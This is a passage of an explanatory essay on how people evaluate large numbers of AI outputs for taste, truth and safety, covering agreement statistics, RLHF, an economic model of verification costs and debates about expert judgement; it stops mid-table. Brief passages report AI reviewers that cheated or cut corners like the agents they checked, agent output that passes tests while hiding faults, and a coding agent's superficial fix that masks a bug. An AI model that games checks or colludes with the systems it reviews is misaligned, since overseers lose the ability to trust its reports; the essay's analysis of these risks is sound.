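# Human evaluation of many AI-generated outputs for taste, truth and safety

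## What it means to evaluate many AI outputs

Human evaluation of AI output means reading or running what a model has produced and deciding what to do with it. Researchers do it to train and test models, and anyone who uses a model's work does some of it too. A model can produce another version of almost anything in seconds, which is usually faster than a person can read it.

Suppose a hospital editor needs a one-page leaflet for patients starting warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. The editor sends the same request to four models and asks each for five drafts. Within minutes the editor has twenty drafts, all about the right length and written like hospital leaflets, and must choose one to print.

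Each draft is a *candidate*, one of several AI outputs for the same task, and the editor is the *evaluator*. The editor has to judge which draft is better, whether what it tells the patient is correct, and whether a patient who follows it could come to harm. A draft can do well on one of these and badly on another. The clearest and warmest draft may give the wrong name for the blood test that patients need, which is probably a harmless error. Another draft may contain no false sentence but be unsafe because it leaves out that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding.

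### Taste, truth and safety

Taste is the ability to tell better from worse when no test or agreed answer settles the matter. The essay *Infinite midwit* contrasts finding the cube root of 38,126, where anyone can check a proposed answer, with working out how to live a good life, where nobody can be sure of having solved the problem. Choosing the warmest leaflet is more like the second problem. Two experienced editors can prefer different drafts without either being wrong, and the nearest thing to a right answer is what most such editors would choose.

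A factual question has a right answer whether or not the evaluators agree on it. *Verification* means establishing that an output is correct and does what the user asked for, and all twenty drafts can fail it. Knowing which draft people prefer doesn't show whether it is correct. Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* gives the example of a user who asks whether mobile phone radiation is linked to brain tumours and is shown a "yes" and a "no" to choose between. The user asked because they didn't know the answer, so they can't tell which response is right.

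Safety is harder to judge, because harm depends on who uses the text and for what. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes this problem. The researchers first had their labellers (the paid evaluators) mark whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the label because it took too much guessing about how people would use the output. For example, a toxic paragraph does damage in a chatbot but may be useful to someone building a toxicity filter. The researchers asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the output contains violent content or denigrates a protected class. Labellers can answer these from the text alone, but the answers are only *proxies*, measurable stand-ins for the harm the researchers cared about.

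Reasons are easiest to check when they are about truth. An evaluator who rejects a draft over the name of a blood test can cite a reference for a colleague to check. A safety objection can be partly checked in the same way, since a pharmacist can confirm what ibuprofen does, but it also involves predicting what patients will do. Reasons for a judgement of taste can be sincere and articulate and still give it little support. In *Diptych* (2026), a study of an AI tool for comparing pieces of music, listeners' judgements after using the tool were often longer and more technical, mentioning stereo width and compression, but expert support for those judgements did not increase to match.

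Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. An editor who picks the leaflet with the third-best style loses only the difference in style between it and the best one. A false statement harms whoever relies on it, and sometimes the publisher too. Huyen cites the case of Air Canada, which had to pay damages after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information. A safety mistake may do irreversible harm. If several of the twenty drafts are good, wrongly rejecting one does almost no harm, but approving a dangerous one may injure someone.

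Evaluators therefore need to know which criterion takes priority when criteria conflict. The InstructGPT instructions put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks. Labelers could make an exception when one output was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless. The exception excluded high-stakes fields such as medical or legal advice, so it would not apply to the hospital leaflet.

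### Ways of asking for a judgement

The editor could give every draft a score, for example from 1 to 7. Scoring is fast, but one person's 5 is another's 6, and an evaluator's own standard can drift between the second draft and the nineteenth. A plain accept or reject carries less information, though it is often the decision the editor eventually has to make. In a *pairwise comparison*, the evaluator sees two candidates and says which is better. A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, with levels, that the evaluator uses to score each candidate. These forms are easy to combine. The InstructGPT labellers gave each output a score from 1 to 7, answered a set of yes-or-no questions about it, and then ranked between four and nine outputs for the same request. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so ranking is an efficient way to collect them.

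*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics and pairwise comparison directly, with 51 practising lawyers and 30 legal tasks. For each task, a model wrote drafts at three levels of quality, under instructions to be excellent, good or intermediate in respects such as precision and depth of analysis. Each lawyer then judged a task either by an expert-written rubric or in pairs. In pairs, the lawyers chose the draft from the higher level 66.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Rubric scores put the higher draft ahead only 54.2% of the time. Comparing a pair took a median of 1.9 minutes, and scoring a draft by rubric took a median of 4.7 minutes.

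Length complicates this apparent win for comparison, because the better drafts were usually longer. When the researchers reversed which draft was longer in 300 matched pairs, they estimated that about two thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better draft was associated with length. A longer legal answer may be more thorough, so this need not be bias, but a fast judgement that relies on length is less useful than it seems. The rubrics may also have been a poor match for the qualities the researchers varied. About three quarters of the criterion-by-criterion comparisons were ties.

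The time saved by pairwise comparison also depends on the number of candidates. Three drafts make three pairs, so the lawyers had as many comparisons to make as drafts to score. Twenty drafts make 190 pairs. At the lawyers' median speeds, comparing every pair would take about six hours, while scoring each draft once by rubric would take a little over an hour and a half, though an evaluator can rank candidates from a fraction of the pairs. A rubric also records why a draft lost, which Yang and colleagues consider an advantage wherever someone will later need to audit the decision. For the leaflet, evaluators could sensibly accept or reject drafts on truth and safety, with written reasons, and then compare the remaining drafts in pairs for style.

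### Measuring agreement between evaluators

Where no answer key exists, researchers usually begin by asking whether evaluators agree with one another. *Inter-rater agreement* is at its simplest the share of cases in which two people reach the same verdict. The trouble is that two people tossing coins would agree half the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that chance alone would produce, then

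$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Say the editor and a pharmacist each accept or reject the twenty drafts:

| | Pharmacist accepts | Pharmacist rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Editor accepts | 6 | 4 |
| Editor rejects | 2 | 8 |

The editor and the pharmacist agree on 14 of 20 drafts, or 70%. The editor accepts 50% of the drafts and the pharmacist accepts 40%. If each had picked at random at those rates, they would both accept 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of drafts and both reject 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%, so they would agree on 50% by chance. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, which means their agreement is 40% of the way from chance to perfect.

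*MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, compared human experts with an *AI judge*, a model that scores the outputs of other models. One side passed 69.1% of the work and the other 69.9%. By the same calculation, they would agree 57.6% of the time by chance. They agreed 96.2% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.91.

Kappa can be low despite frequent agreement when nearly every verdict is the same. Suppose the editor and the pharmacist each accept 18 of the twenty drafts but reject different ones. They agree on 16 drafts, or 80%, which is better than before. But chance agreement is now 82%, so kappa falls to −0.11. The same problem arose in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), in which 45 scientists rated individual criticisms taken from peer reviews of scientific papers. On whether a human-written criticism was correct, two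 scientists gave the same answer 84.7% of the time, yet kappa was 0.12, because they judged the great majority of the criticisms correct. An alternative coefficient, Gwet's AC1, which assumes little chance agreement when one verdict dominates, was 0.81 on the same answers.

The choice of agreement measure can change the conclusion. Across human and AI criticisms together, the scientists agreed 86% of the time on correctness (a question of truth) and 60% of the time on significance (closer to taste). That gap remains under AC1 (0.82 against 0.44) but almost disappears under kappa (0.28 against 0.31). Some of the raw gap also arises because correctness had two options and significance had three. It still seems that people agree more readily on truth than on taste, but the size of the difference is much less certain than the percentages suggest.

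Agreement also varies within a single rubric, and raters can disagree even on a criterion that is written down. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), human raters scored students' written answers on an economics task. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that handles more than two raters, was 0.68 on a formal yes-or-no criterion and 0.17 on the quality of the argumentation.

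Evaluators can agree closely and still all be wrong. For example, two editors who both favour longer leaflets will tend to choose the same one even when a shorter leaflet is better.

### Where people evaluate AI outputs

Some human judgements go into training. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers start with a language model that can follow instructions (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). They collect people's preferences between outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Then they adjust the language model so that its outputs receive higher predicted rewards. For InstructGPT, the difference between two outputs' rewards represented the log odds that a labeller would prefer one to the other, so a difference of 1 meant a 73% chance that the labeller would prefer the higher-scoring output. About 40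 contractors supplied the judgements, and those who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The developers told them to put helpfulness first during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests.

RLHF is now one of several training stages. According to Lambert, it mainly shapes style and preferences that are hard to quantify, while a newer method trains models on tasks whose answers can be verified. Training is thus roughly divided between taste and truth. Rubrics fall somewhere in between. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used them as the training signal in medicine and science, and found that model-written rubrics matched human preferences more closely when they drew on reference answers, which stood in for expert supervision.

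People also judge outputs to test a model, ideally before its release. For *GDPval* (2025), a set of tasks taken from real occupations, experts in each occupation ranked pieces of work without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. A single comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts agreed 71% of the time. In *MKA*, the experts also didn't know which model had done the work, but they marked each criterion of a rubric as pass or fail, with a written reason, and agreed 99.8% of the time. Much of that difference is probably because it is easier to agree on whether a report contains a required figure than on which of two reports is better.

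Most evaluation is ordinary work that nobody records. A reply in the forum thread *What's the point of multiple agents?* explains that the code editor Cursor can run one request on several models at once, each in its own copy of the project, and the user then compares the results and applies one. Kompella's *We are all now editors, curators, critics* describes a musician choosing between 50 AI-generated chord progressions and a brand team with a dozen versions of an advertisement. Programmers have felt the strain of reviewing early, as AI writes more of their code. In *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, Willison (2025) says he at first doubted that running several coding agents made sense, because the limit was how fast one person could review the output of even a single agent, but he gradually began doing it anyway.

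### Why fluent output takes longer to judge

Better drafts often take longer to evaluate. An evaluator can reject a draft after finding one serious fault, which tends to be easy to see in poor work. Before accepting a draft, the evaluator has to check every claim against something outside the text to be satisfied that no serious fault exists. In Huyen's example, an evaluator can reject a gibberish book summary in a moment but may have to read the book to judge a coherent one.

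Hurried evaluators can miss many errors in a translation. In a standard evaluation campaign for machine translation, evaluators spent a median of 34 seconds on each segment, which is roughly a paragraph. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, gave English-to-Russian translations from the same campaign to professional translators with no time pressure. The professionals took 6.3 minutes per segment and marked about seven times as many errors (4.66 against 0.65). Their ratings separated the eight translators being compared, seven machine systems and a human reference, into seven distinguishable groups, while the campaign's scores had left seven of the eight in a single group. The professionals were also better qualified than the campaign's evaluators and used a different protocol, so time was not the only difference. A third set of evaluators,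 less qualified than the professionals but using nearly the same protocol as the campaign, took about two and a half minutes per segment and marked 3.34 errors. Who the evaluators are and how much time they take seem to matter more than the protocol.

However, bad writing takes longer to evaluate when evaluators must mark every error, because there are more errors to mark. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) found that annotation time rose with the length of the translation and, more weakly, with the number of suspected errors. Fluent writing takes longer when the evaluator has to accept or reject it, as an editor does.

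Polished prose used to take effort, so readers could treat polish as some evidence of care. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested this on preprints (papers posted before peer review) from 2023 onwards in three large online repositories. More complex writing went with a better chance of later publication in a peer-reviewed venue among papers with no sign of AI help, but with a worse chance among papers with signs of it. Publication is a rough proxy for quality, and the data stop in June 2024, but peer-review scores at a large machine learning conference showed the same reversal. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) uses the term "Fluency Trap" for the resulting hazard that readers keep trusting fluent text as though it still took effort to write.

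### Three views of where this leads

If producing candidates is easy and judging them is slow, people will spend more of their work judging, but they disagree about what follows. Kompella expects evaluation to be the decisive human contribution, above all the willingness to say that something is not good enough. Others hold that people acquire and keep good judgement only by doing the work themselves, so those who only check will gradually lose the ability to check well. *Taste Is Not a Moat* describes human taste as a decaying edge, because it is valuable only relative to what models do by default, and models will learn to judge as well.

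## The view that checking becomes the main human contribution

In February 2026, several well-known people in the software industry predicted, within a few days of one another, that taste would become more valuable as AI did more of the work. *Is taste a 'new core skill'?* (2026), a Business Insider article about the exchange, quotes Paul Graham, co-founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, who wrote that once anyone can make anything, "the big differentiator is what you choose to make". Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, called taste "a new core skill". Dane Knecht, chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare, agreed with Graham and linked to his own January post, which said that taste would set engineers apart in 2026.

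### Choosing, judging and answering for the result

People who make this prediction have different tasks in mind. Graham and Knecht both mean choosing what to make. *Have good taste?* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports Knecht's view that building is now easy and the hard part is knowing what to build and what to leave out. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, similarly warns that people who don't deliberately develop intuition and taste will be surrounded by very productive AI systems, with no good idea of what to give them to do next (quoted in Gilman, *How To Future-Proof Your Career In The Age Of AI*).

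Gilman himself expects the most valuable skill to be evaluating a hundred AI-generated options and finding the connections that matter, roughly what the hospital editor does with twenty leaflets. Brockman's sentence could refer to either job. Matt Slotnick, co-founder of the software company Poggio, complained during the February exchange that talk of taste works because it is "nebulous, unassailable, and it feeds the ego".

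In his newsletter, Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith adds a third job for people, which is to answer for the result. Scientists who publish unverified research under their names can lose their reputations or their positions. Smith therefore expects science to still need people even if AI does all the difficult parts.

Choosing the goals, judging the outputs and answering for the results are separate jobs, and a person can keep one without the others. A hospital could decide what its leaflet must cover, let an AI judge pick the best of twenty drafts, and still be accountable to a patient harmed by the leaflet. Evidence that reviewers are short of time is relevant to judging but has little bearing on who should choose the goals.

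Smith also argues that people will go on judging AI's work. As AI gets better at the objective parts of a task, he expects people to check less for competence and more for whether the work is what somebody wanted. A slide deck can be accurate and attractive and still not be the one the boss needed. Smith thinks people will always have a comparative advantage at knowing what they want, though he concedes that they are often bad at knowing what will make them happy. He grants that a powerful enough AI might predict people's wants better than they can, but he expects such a system to have its own goals, so someone would still need to check its work against people's goals.

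### The cost of making and the cost of checking

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) turns the idea into an economic model. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can work with broad autonomy across many tasks. Catalini and colleagues expect machines to take over any work that people can measure, however skilled or prestigious, whereas economists have usually expected routine work to go first. In *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, a talk at a California state senator's town hall, Wu (2026) said that "if it can be measured, it can be industrialized". Clark (2026), who covered the paper in his newsletter, Import AI, took its conclusion to be that people should put their effort into monitoring and verifying AI agents, and into craft work that buyers value because a person did it.

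The model lines up every task in the economy from the easiest to automate ($i = 0$) to the hardest ($i = 1$). Each task has a cost to automate:

$$c_A(i) = \frac{i}{K_C}$$

Here $K_C$ is the effective scale of AI, which combines computing power with the public and private knowledge that AI systems can use. As $K_C$ grows, every task becomes cheaper to automate. A firm gives a task to an AI agent once doing so costs less than $w$, the wage it would pay a person.

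Each task also has a cost to verify:

$$c_H(i) = w \cdot \frac{t_{fb}(i)}{S_{nm}}$$

$t_{fb}$ is the feedback latency, the time it takes for an outcome to become known. A compiler reports an error in milliseconds, while a venture capital investment may take years to fail. $S_{nm}$ is the stock of human experience, which lets an expert foresee an outcome without waiting for it. The firm pays for checking only if the cost is below its budget $B$, the most it will spend on verifying that task. For the warfarin leaflet, someone can check the name of the blood test in a reference book in a minute. Finding out whether patients who read the leaflet bleed less often would take months, though an experienced pharmacist might make a good guess.

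Latency in this model includes the time a person stays responsible for a decision, as well as the time spent reading. A partner in an investment firm who approves a deal is responsible for it until it succeeds or fails, so the approval is a large commitment even if the paperwork took an afternoon.

The two costs divide work into four regimes:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
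| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Catalini and colleagues worry most about the runaway risk zone. One of their examples is a program that passes all its functional tests but contains a vulnerability that nobody notices until something triggers it.

They call the share of tasks that agents can do affordably, minus the share that people can verify affordably, the *measurability gap*. An example with invented numbers shows how it opens. Suppose the wage and the checking budget are both 1, and feedback latency rises with difficulty so that $t_{fb}(i) = i$. If human experience is 0.5, people can afford to check the easier half of all tasks. When $K_C$ is 0.4, agents do the easiest 40% of tasks, and people can check all of them. If $K_C$ doubles to 0.8, agents do 80% of tasks but people can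 still check only 50%, so 30% of tasks are in the runaway risk zone. If experience then falls from 0.5 to 0.4, that share rises to 40%.

Hiring better experts may not help. Experience makes reviewers faster but also raises their pay, and Catalini and colleagues consider the case where pay rises more than speed does. If a reviewer with four times the experience works four times as fast but earns eight times as much, each check costs twice as much. In fields like that, firms can least afford to have their best reviewers check most of the work.

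### Why unverified work pays the firm that uses it

A firm doesn't have to stop at the tasks it can check. In the model, it chooses its checking budget to minimise the cost of checking plus the harm it expects to pay for:

$$\mathcal{C}(B) + \ell \, (1 - \tau)\,(1 - s_v(B))\, L_a$$

$\mathcal{C}(B)$ is the cost of checking, and $L_a$ is the amount of agent work in use. $s_v$ is the share of that work that people verify, which rises with the budget. Alignment, $\tau$, is how closely the agents' behaviour matches what people intended, from 0 to 1. $\ell$ is what each unit of unchecked, misaligned work costs the firm itself through lawsuits, insurance premiums or lost reputation.

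Suppose a firm uses 1,000 units of agent work with alignment of 0.9 and verifies half of it. Then 50 bad units (0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000) escape checking. Verifying 80% would cut this to 20. If each bad unit costs the firm $100, the extra checking saves it $3,000. If most of the harm falls on other people and the firm pays only $5 a unit, it saves $150. If the extra checking costs $1,000, the firm will do it in the first case and skip it in the second.

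In this model, better alignment also lowers the firm's best checking budget, because each unchecked unit is less likely to be bad. That is reasonable for the firm, but it means checking may decline as AI systems improve, even for tasks where a rare failure would be very harmful.

The temptation to skip checking is stronger when failures take time to appear, because unverified output can meet its targets and earn revenue until they do. Catalini and colleagues call this output "counterfeit utility" and compare it to a hedge fund that earns steady returns by taking on hidden risk. Each firm also has a reason to check less than would be best for everyone, because its checking produces precedents and tools that other firms can use.

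The paper's remedy is to make firms pay for failures, by law or through insurance. In the earlier example, raising the checking budget from 1 to 1.6 would let people check every automated task. Catalini expects a business to grow up around this. In an interview with Murray in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, he calls it "liability as a service" and says the companies that can understand and underwrite the risks will be the ones that profit. People would then set the aim before the machines start, and check and insure the output afterwards.

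### Two forces that wear down human checking

Human experience is not a fixed quantity in the model. It grows with practice and fades without it:

$$\dot{S}_{nm} = T_m + T_{sim} - d\,S_{nm}$$

Experience settles at $(T_m + T_{sim})/d$, where $T_m$ is the time people spend on measurable work, $T_{sim}$ is the time they spend on simulated practice, and $d$ is the rate at which experience fades. If agents take on half of the measurable work and nobody adds simulated practice, experience eventually halves and the cost of every check doubles. Catalini and colleagues call this the Missing Junior Loop, because junior staff have traditionally learned by doing the work that agents now take over. Whether people need that work to learn good judgement is a separate dispute, and the equation simply assumes that they need some kind of practice.

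The second force, the Codifier's Curse, affects people who are already experts. Whenever a lawyer marks up a contract or an engineer corrects an agent's code, the firm can record the correction and use it as training data. This increases the private knowledge available to AI, raises $K_C$, and makes the expert's tasks cheaper to automate. Experts as a group might gain by withholding what they know, but an individual expert who refuses to share gains little, because another expert with similar knowledge will provide it for pay.

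The Codifier's Curse is a problem for the view that checking will become the main human contribution, because the more time people spend checking, the more examples of good checking they supply that machines could learn from. Catalini and colleagues accept this and describe the human advantage as a retreating frontier. They also think simulated practice can only bring people up to the current frontier of knowledge, because a machine could learn any task that can be perfectly simulated.

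### Evidence that review already limits output

Teams that run AI agents for real users mostly depend on people to evaluate them. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 306 people who build agents, analysed the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use, and interviewed 20 teams. They found that 74% of the deployed agents relied mainly on human evaluation, and 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

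Every survey question was optional, so several of the published percentages rest on only 53 to 69 answers. The researchers recruited respondents largely through events and professional networks, gathered the answers between July and October 2025, and warn against reading the figures as fixed rates for the whole industry. The 74% figure also describes how teams evaluate agents and doesn't show that evaluation holds them back. Three quarters of teams did without formal benchmarks, partly because suitable ones were scarce and hard to build. Some teams may therefore rely on people more because good tests are scarce than because they trust human judgement.

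A small study by two Microsoft researchers comes closer to measuring the strain. In *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI. The AI Worked*, Sankaran and Banerjee (2026) gave three teams of four AI researchers 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper with whatever AI help they liked. An observer with each team logged what the team did with the AI's output. Of 33 logged interactions, the teams accepted one unchanged, modified five and rejected none. The log contains no decision for the other 27.

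A missing log entry doesn't show that nobody evaluated the output, since a researcher may have decided privately or the observer may have been too busy to write it down. But the participants' comments are consistent with the log. One team wrote that it had "no time to consume AI generated results", and two admitted to continuing when they should have been vetting. About half an hour in, one team decided to design its experiment without AI. At the end, all the teams asked to work through the stages in order instead of in parallel, and none asked for a stronger model.

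An automated system given the same problem wrote a complete draft paper without human help. Nobody scored the papers for quality, so the study can't show whether the automated draft was worse. The study also had no comparison group working without AI, and the short 100-minute deadline alone might explain much of the skipped checking.

Academic journals face a similar problem over a longer period. Smith describes an audit that ran submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* through an AI-text detector. Submissions were rising steeply, and the detector classed most of the new ones as wholly or mostly AI-generated. He also cites an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers, which found that fabricated references had become much more common since language models came into wide use. The rise in submissions gives reviewers more to read, and the increase in fabricated references suggests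 that some errors get past them. Neither finding reveals much about the average quality of the new papers, since, as Smith points out, a detector can't measure a text's quality.

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) gives a small example of how the Fluency Trap could mislead hurried reviewers. It tests three ways of using language models on one problem in economic theory, each with a different amount of built-in checking, and the result that looked most finished was the least verified.

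### Checking stays expensive when machines do it

Checking can cost more than making even when an AI does the checking. *VEX-Bench* (2026) compared the cost of writing misinformation articles with language models to the cost of fact-checking them with AI agents. For two of the cheapest models, an article cost about 0.1 cents to write and more than 20 cents to check. Web searches made up about two thirds of the checking cost on average, because the agents had to find evidence that the articles didn't contain.

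That strongly supports the claim that checking costs more than making, but it supports much more weakly the claim that people will do the checking. Twenty cents pays for about 24 seconds of work by someone earning $30 an hour. If the agents check well enough, a publisher with thousands of articles will use them for most of the checking, however much more it costs than making the articles.

*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) argues that better AI will not close the gap in science. Even if the best systems become very reliable, people can keep submitting work from worse ones. Better generation also lets one person produce many more plausible papers, but someone still has to apply better checking to each paper separately. The first reason seems right to me only for places that accept work from anyone, such as journals, because a company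 can control which systems its staff use.

The second reason is weaker if each check costs cents. *NOVA* (2026) formally states the general point that when checking costs far more than generating, the number of candidates that can be checked limits the rate of discovery, whether the checker is a human or an AI.

### Why few people can test the strongest models

Checking the best models' work may need people who are rarer than reviewers in general. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, make this argument about benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that developers use to compare models. They treat a model's score as

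$$\text{score} = q + \xi + \frac{\epsilon}{V}$$

where $q$ is the model's true quality, $\xi$ is a systematic bias (for example, because the training data included some of the questions), $\epsilon$ is random noise and $V$ is the benchmark's validity. If validity halves, the variance of the noise quadruples, and real differences between models become harder to see.

A benchmark becomes less valid as models improve. A question separates models best when its difficulty is close to what the strongest of them can do, and not at all when they all get it right or all get it wrong. Models passed the human level on SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, within eighteen months of its release. Many people can write easy replacement questions, but a hard one needs an expert who can anticipate what models will still get wrong and establish the right answer. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost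 of such questions rises faster and faster as they get harder. They add that a private company captures only part of the value of a good benchmark, so it will invest less than society would want.

As evidence, they use data on more than a thousand credentialed professionals from the platform micro1, and report a pay premium for judgement that is hard to write down as rules. We would expect a premium if people with this judgement are scarce, but it doesn't show how steeply the cost rises with difficulty. The model also ties a question's difficulty to the quality of the human expert who wrote it, which leaves out questions that AI systems might write.

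Once an expert has written a hard test question with a definite answer, a computer can mark thousands of responses to it. The shortage of experts matters more where there is no answer key and someone has to judge each new output, such as a leaflet, for its tone or the harm it might do.

### Whether the scarce work stays with people

Catalini and colleagues do not fit their model to data. They take the wage, the checking budget and the growth of computing power as given, and they only sketch the part about firms deploying too much unverified work. The model shows how a gap between making and checking could widen, but not what share of work is now in the runaway risk zone or how quickly that share is changing.

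Part of the conclusion also follows from a definition. Catalini and colleagues reclassify any part of the checking as execution once people can measure it, for instance with a test that a program must pass, so human verification includes only what nobody has yet learned to measure. By this definition, people will always do the verification, but the amount of it could shrink to almost nothing.

Catalini and colleagues' most important assumption is about AI that checks AI. In their model, computing power lowers the cost of automation but not the cost of human verification, so more computing power necessarily favours making over checking. When they allow AI to do the verifying, the cost of verification also falls towards zero. People are still needed at that point because the model includes a penalty for shared blind spots, since an AI checker with the same training as the AI worker tends to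 miss the same errors. They assume this penalty is large but do not estimate it.

Shared blind spots are a problem when AI systems check each other's work. Smith cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who found that AI systems assigned to review the work of others that had cheated or cut corners often cheated or cut corners too. But the problem probably varies a great deal in severity, and should be smaller when the checker has different training or can run the program it is checking. Catalini and colleagues themselves give mathematical proofs as a case where checking is much easier than understanding how the machine found the answer.

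A shortage of checkers shows that checking is valuable and that nobody can yet do enough of it cheaply, but not that people will stay better at it than AI. The shortage also gives AI companies a strong reason to automate checking. Matt Shumer, an AI entrepreneur who took part in the February exchange, replied to the enthusiasts that an AI can learn taste if it can train on it.

Smith's appeal to comparative advantage is a partial answer. People can have a comparative advantage at judging even if AI judges better, provided that AI's lead is larger in other work and there isn't enough AI to do everything. It would then make sense to leave the judging to people. The argument is weaker if firms can cheaply run more copies of a good AI judge, because few would pay a person much more than the copies cost.

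People can be held responsible for a result even if they aren't the better judges of it. A law can require a named person to approve every patient leaflet, whatever AI can do. Catalini and colleagues think whoever accepts liability must also be able to verify cheaply, or the risk would ruin them. But an insurer could do that with sampled audits, past failure rates and AI judges, while reading very little of the work. A pharmacist who approves sixty leaflets an hour is responsible for all of them but probably hasn't checked many.

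## The view that good judgement depends on doing the work

Some writers argue that someone who only evaluates AI output may never acquire good judgement, and that an expert who stops doing the work will gradually lose it. For example, a pharmacist who approves leaflets can recognise a dangerous one partly because of years spent dispensing drugs and answering patients' questions. These writers worry about the next pharmacist, whose career may begin with approving AI-written leaflets.

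In *Earning taste and judgment*, Osmani (2026), a software engineer, attributes almost all of his taste and judgement to thousands of repetitions of routine work, such as fixing bugs, and none to talent. "Agents took the reps," he writes, so junior programmers now have to acquire taste on purpose. One of his examples, from Scott Hanselman of Microsoft, is a program with a fault that appears only when two of its processes finish in the wrong order. An AI agent's "fix" is to insert a short pause. A senior developer sees that the fault is still there, but a junior developer releases the code without reviewing it, and the site later crashes.

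In *But where does taste come from?*, Lemmer-Webber (2026) argues that taste has to come from "doing the practice yourself". People try something and dislike the result, or a lucky accident becomes part of their style. Lemmer-Webber also thinks that using generative AI makes people "nose-blind" to its faults. The evidence is an anecdote about a blogger whose readers complained that a post sounded like AI. The blogger admitted to having read model output every day for a year, and said its cadence had probably got into their writing.

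Raj Nandan Sharma has a different objection, which *The system can generate options. It cannot supply ownership*, by Belshaw, quotes at length. Sharma calls picking the best of many finished outputs a useful role but "too small", because important work has usually come from people who built things under constraints and had to live with the consequences. He compares the evaluator to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, a model that learns to tell real images, for example, from those made by a second model, the generator. The discriminator is there to improve the generator and isn't part of the finished product. An evaluator with excellent judgement could still end up in that position, so Sharma's argument is about how secure and worthwhile the role is, while Osmani and Lemmer-Webber make a claim about ability, which is easier to test.

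### The conditions for good judgement

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume thought the joint verdict of true judges was the nearest thing to a standard of taste, and that such judges were rare. They need good sense, freedom from prejudice, and an ability to perceive small differences, which they sharpen by practice and by comparing works of different quality. Hume illustrates this ability with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from the same barrel, and people laugh when one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Both are proved right when the barrel is emptied and a key on a leather strap is found at the bottom.

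Hume uses "practice" mainly to mean looking closely and often at works of one kind. He doesn't require a critic of poetry to write poems, so his account only partly supports Lemmer-Webber.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about expert intuition, and in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they set out what they could agree on. They trust an expert's quick judgement if the environment is regular enough that the cues the expert notices predict what happens, and if the expert has had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Experienced firefighters often meet both conditions, and stock pickers generally don't. Kahneman and Klein warn that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold, because people also grow confident in environments where there is little to learn.

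Someone who reviews AI output all day gets more of Hume's kind of practice than any eighteenth-century critic could, but good comparisons are harder to find. The hospital editor compares twenty drafts from four models, which may resemble one another more than they resemble the best leaflet a person has written. An editor who reads nothing else may start to think the best of the twenty is good. If Lemmer-Webber is right about nose-blindness, long exposure also creates a prejudice in favour of the usual AI style.

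Some tasks have a more regular environment than others. The same fault in a program tends to cause the same kind of failure, but the signs of a weak AI draft can change whenever developers release a new model. For example, clumsy phrasing might be a fairly reliable sign of factual errors in leaflets written by one model but not in those written by its successor.

The lack of feedback is the bigger problem. A programmer who approves a faulty change may find out within minutes, when a test fails. The hospital editor may never hear that patients misread the leaflet, and can't learn how the nineteen rejected drafts would have done. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, the editor may be no better at judging the thousandth leaflet than the hundredth, though much more confident.

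Doing the work often supplies the missing feedback. A programmer who writes code, for example, also runs it and sees it fail. But a reviewer could get feedback without writing anything. The hospital could try each leaflet on a few patients and tell the editor what they misunderstood. The practical question is whether good judgement requires doing the work or only getting the feedback that usually comes with it.

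### Judging ideas before anyone has tried them

The best evidence on what judges miss when nobody has done the work comes from a study of research ideas. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had other researchers carry out ideas that expert reviewers had already scored as written proposals. The ideas were all for new ways of prompting language models. Human experts wrote 19 of them, and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote 24.

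Forty-three researchers each chose some topics and received a random idea on one of them, without knowing whether it came from a person or a model. They could adjust details of the experiments but couldn't change the proposed method. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper on the results. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the finished projects from 1 to 10.

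| | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
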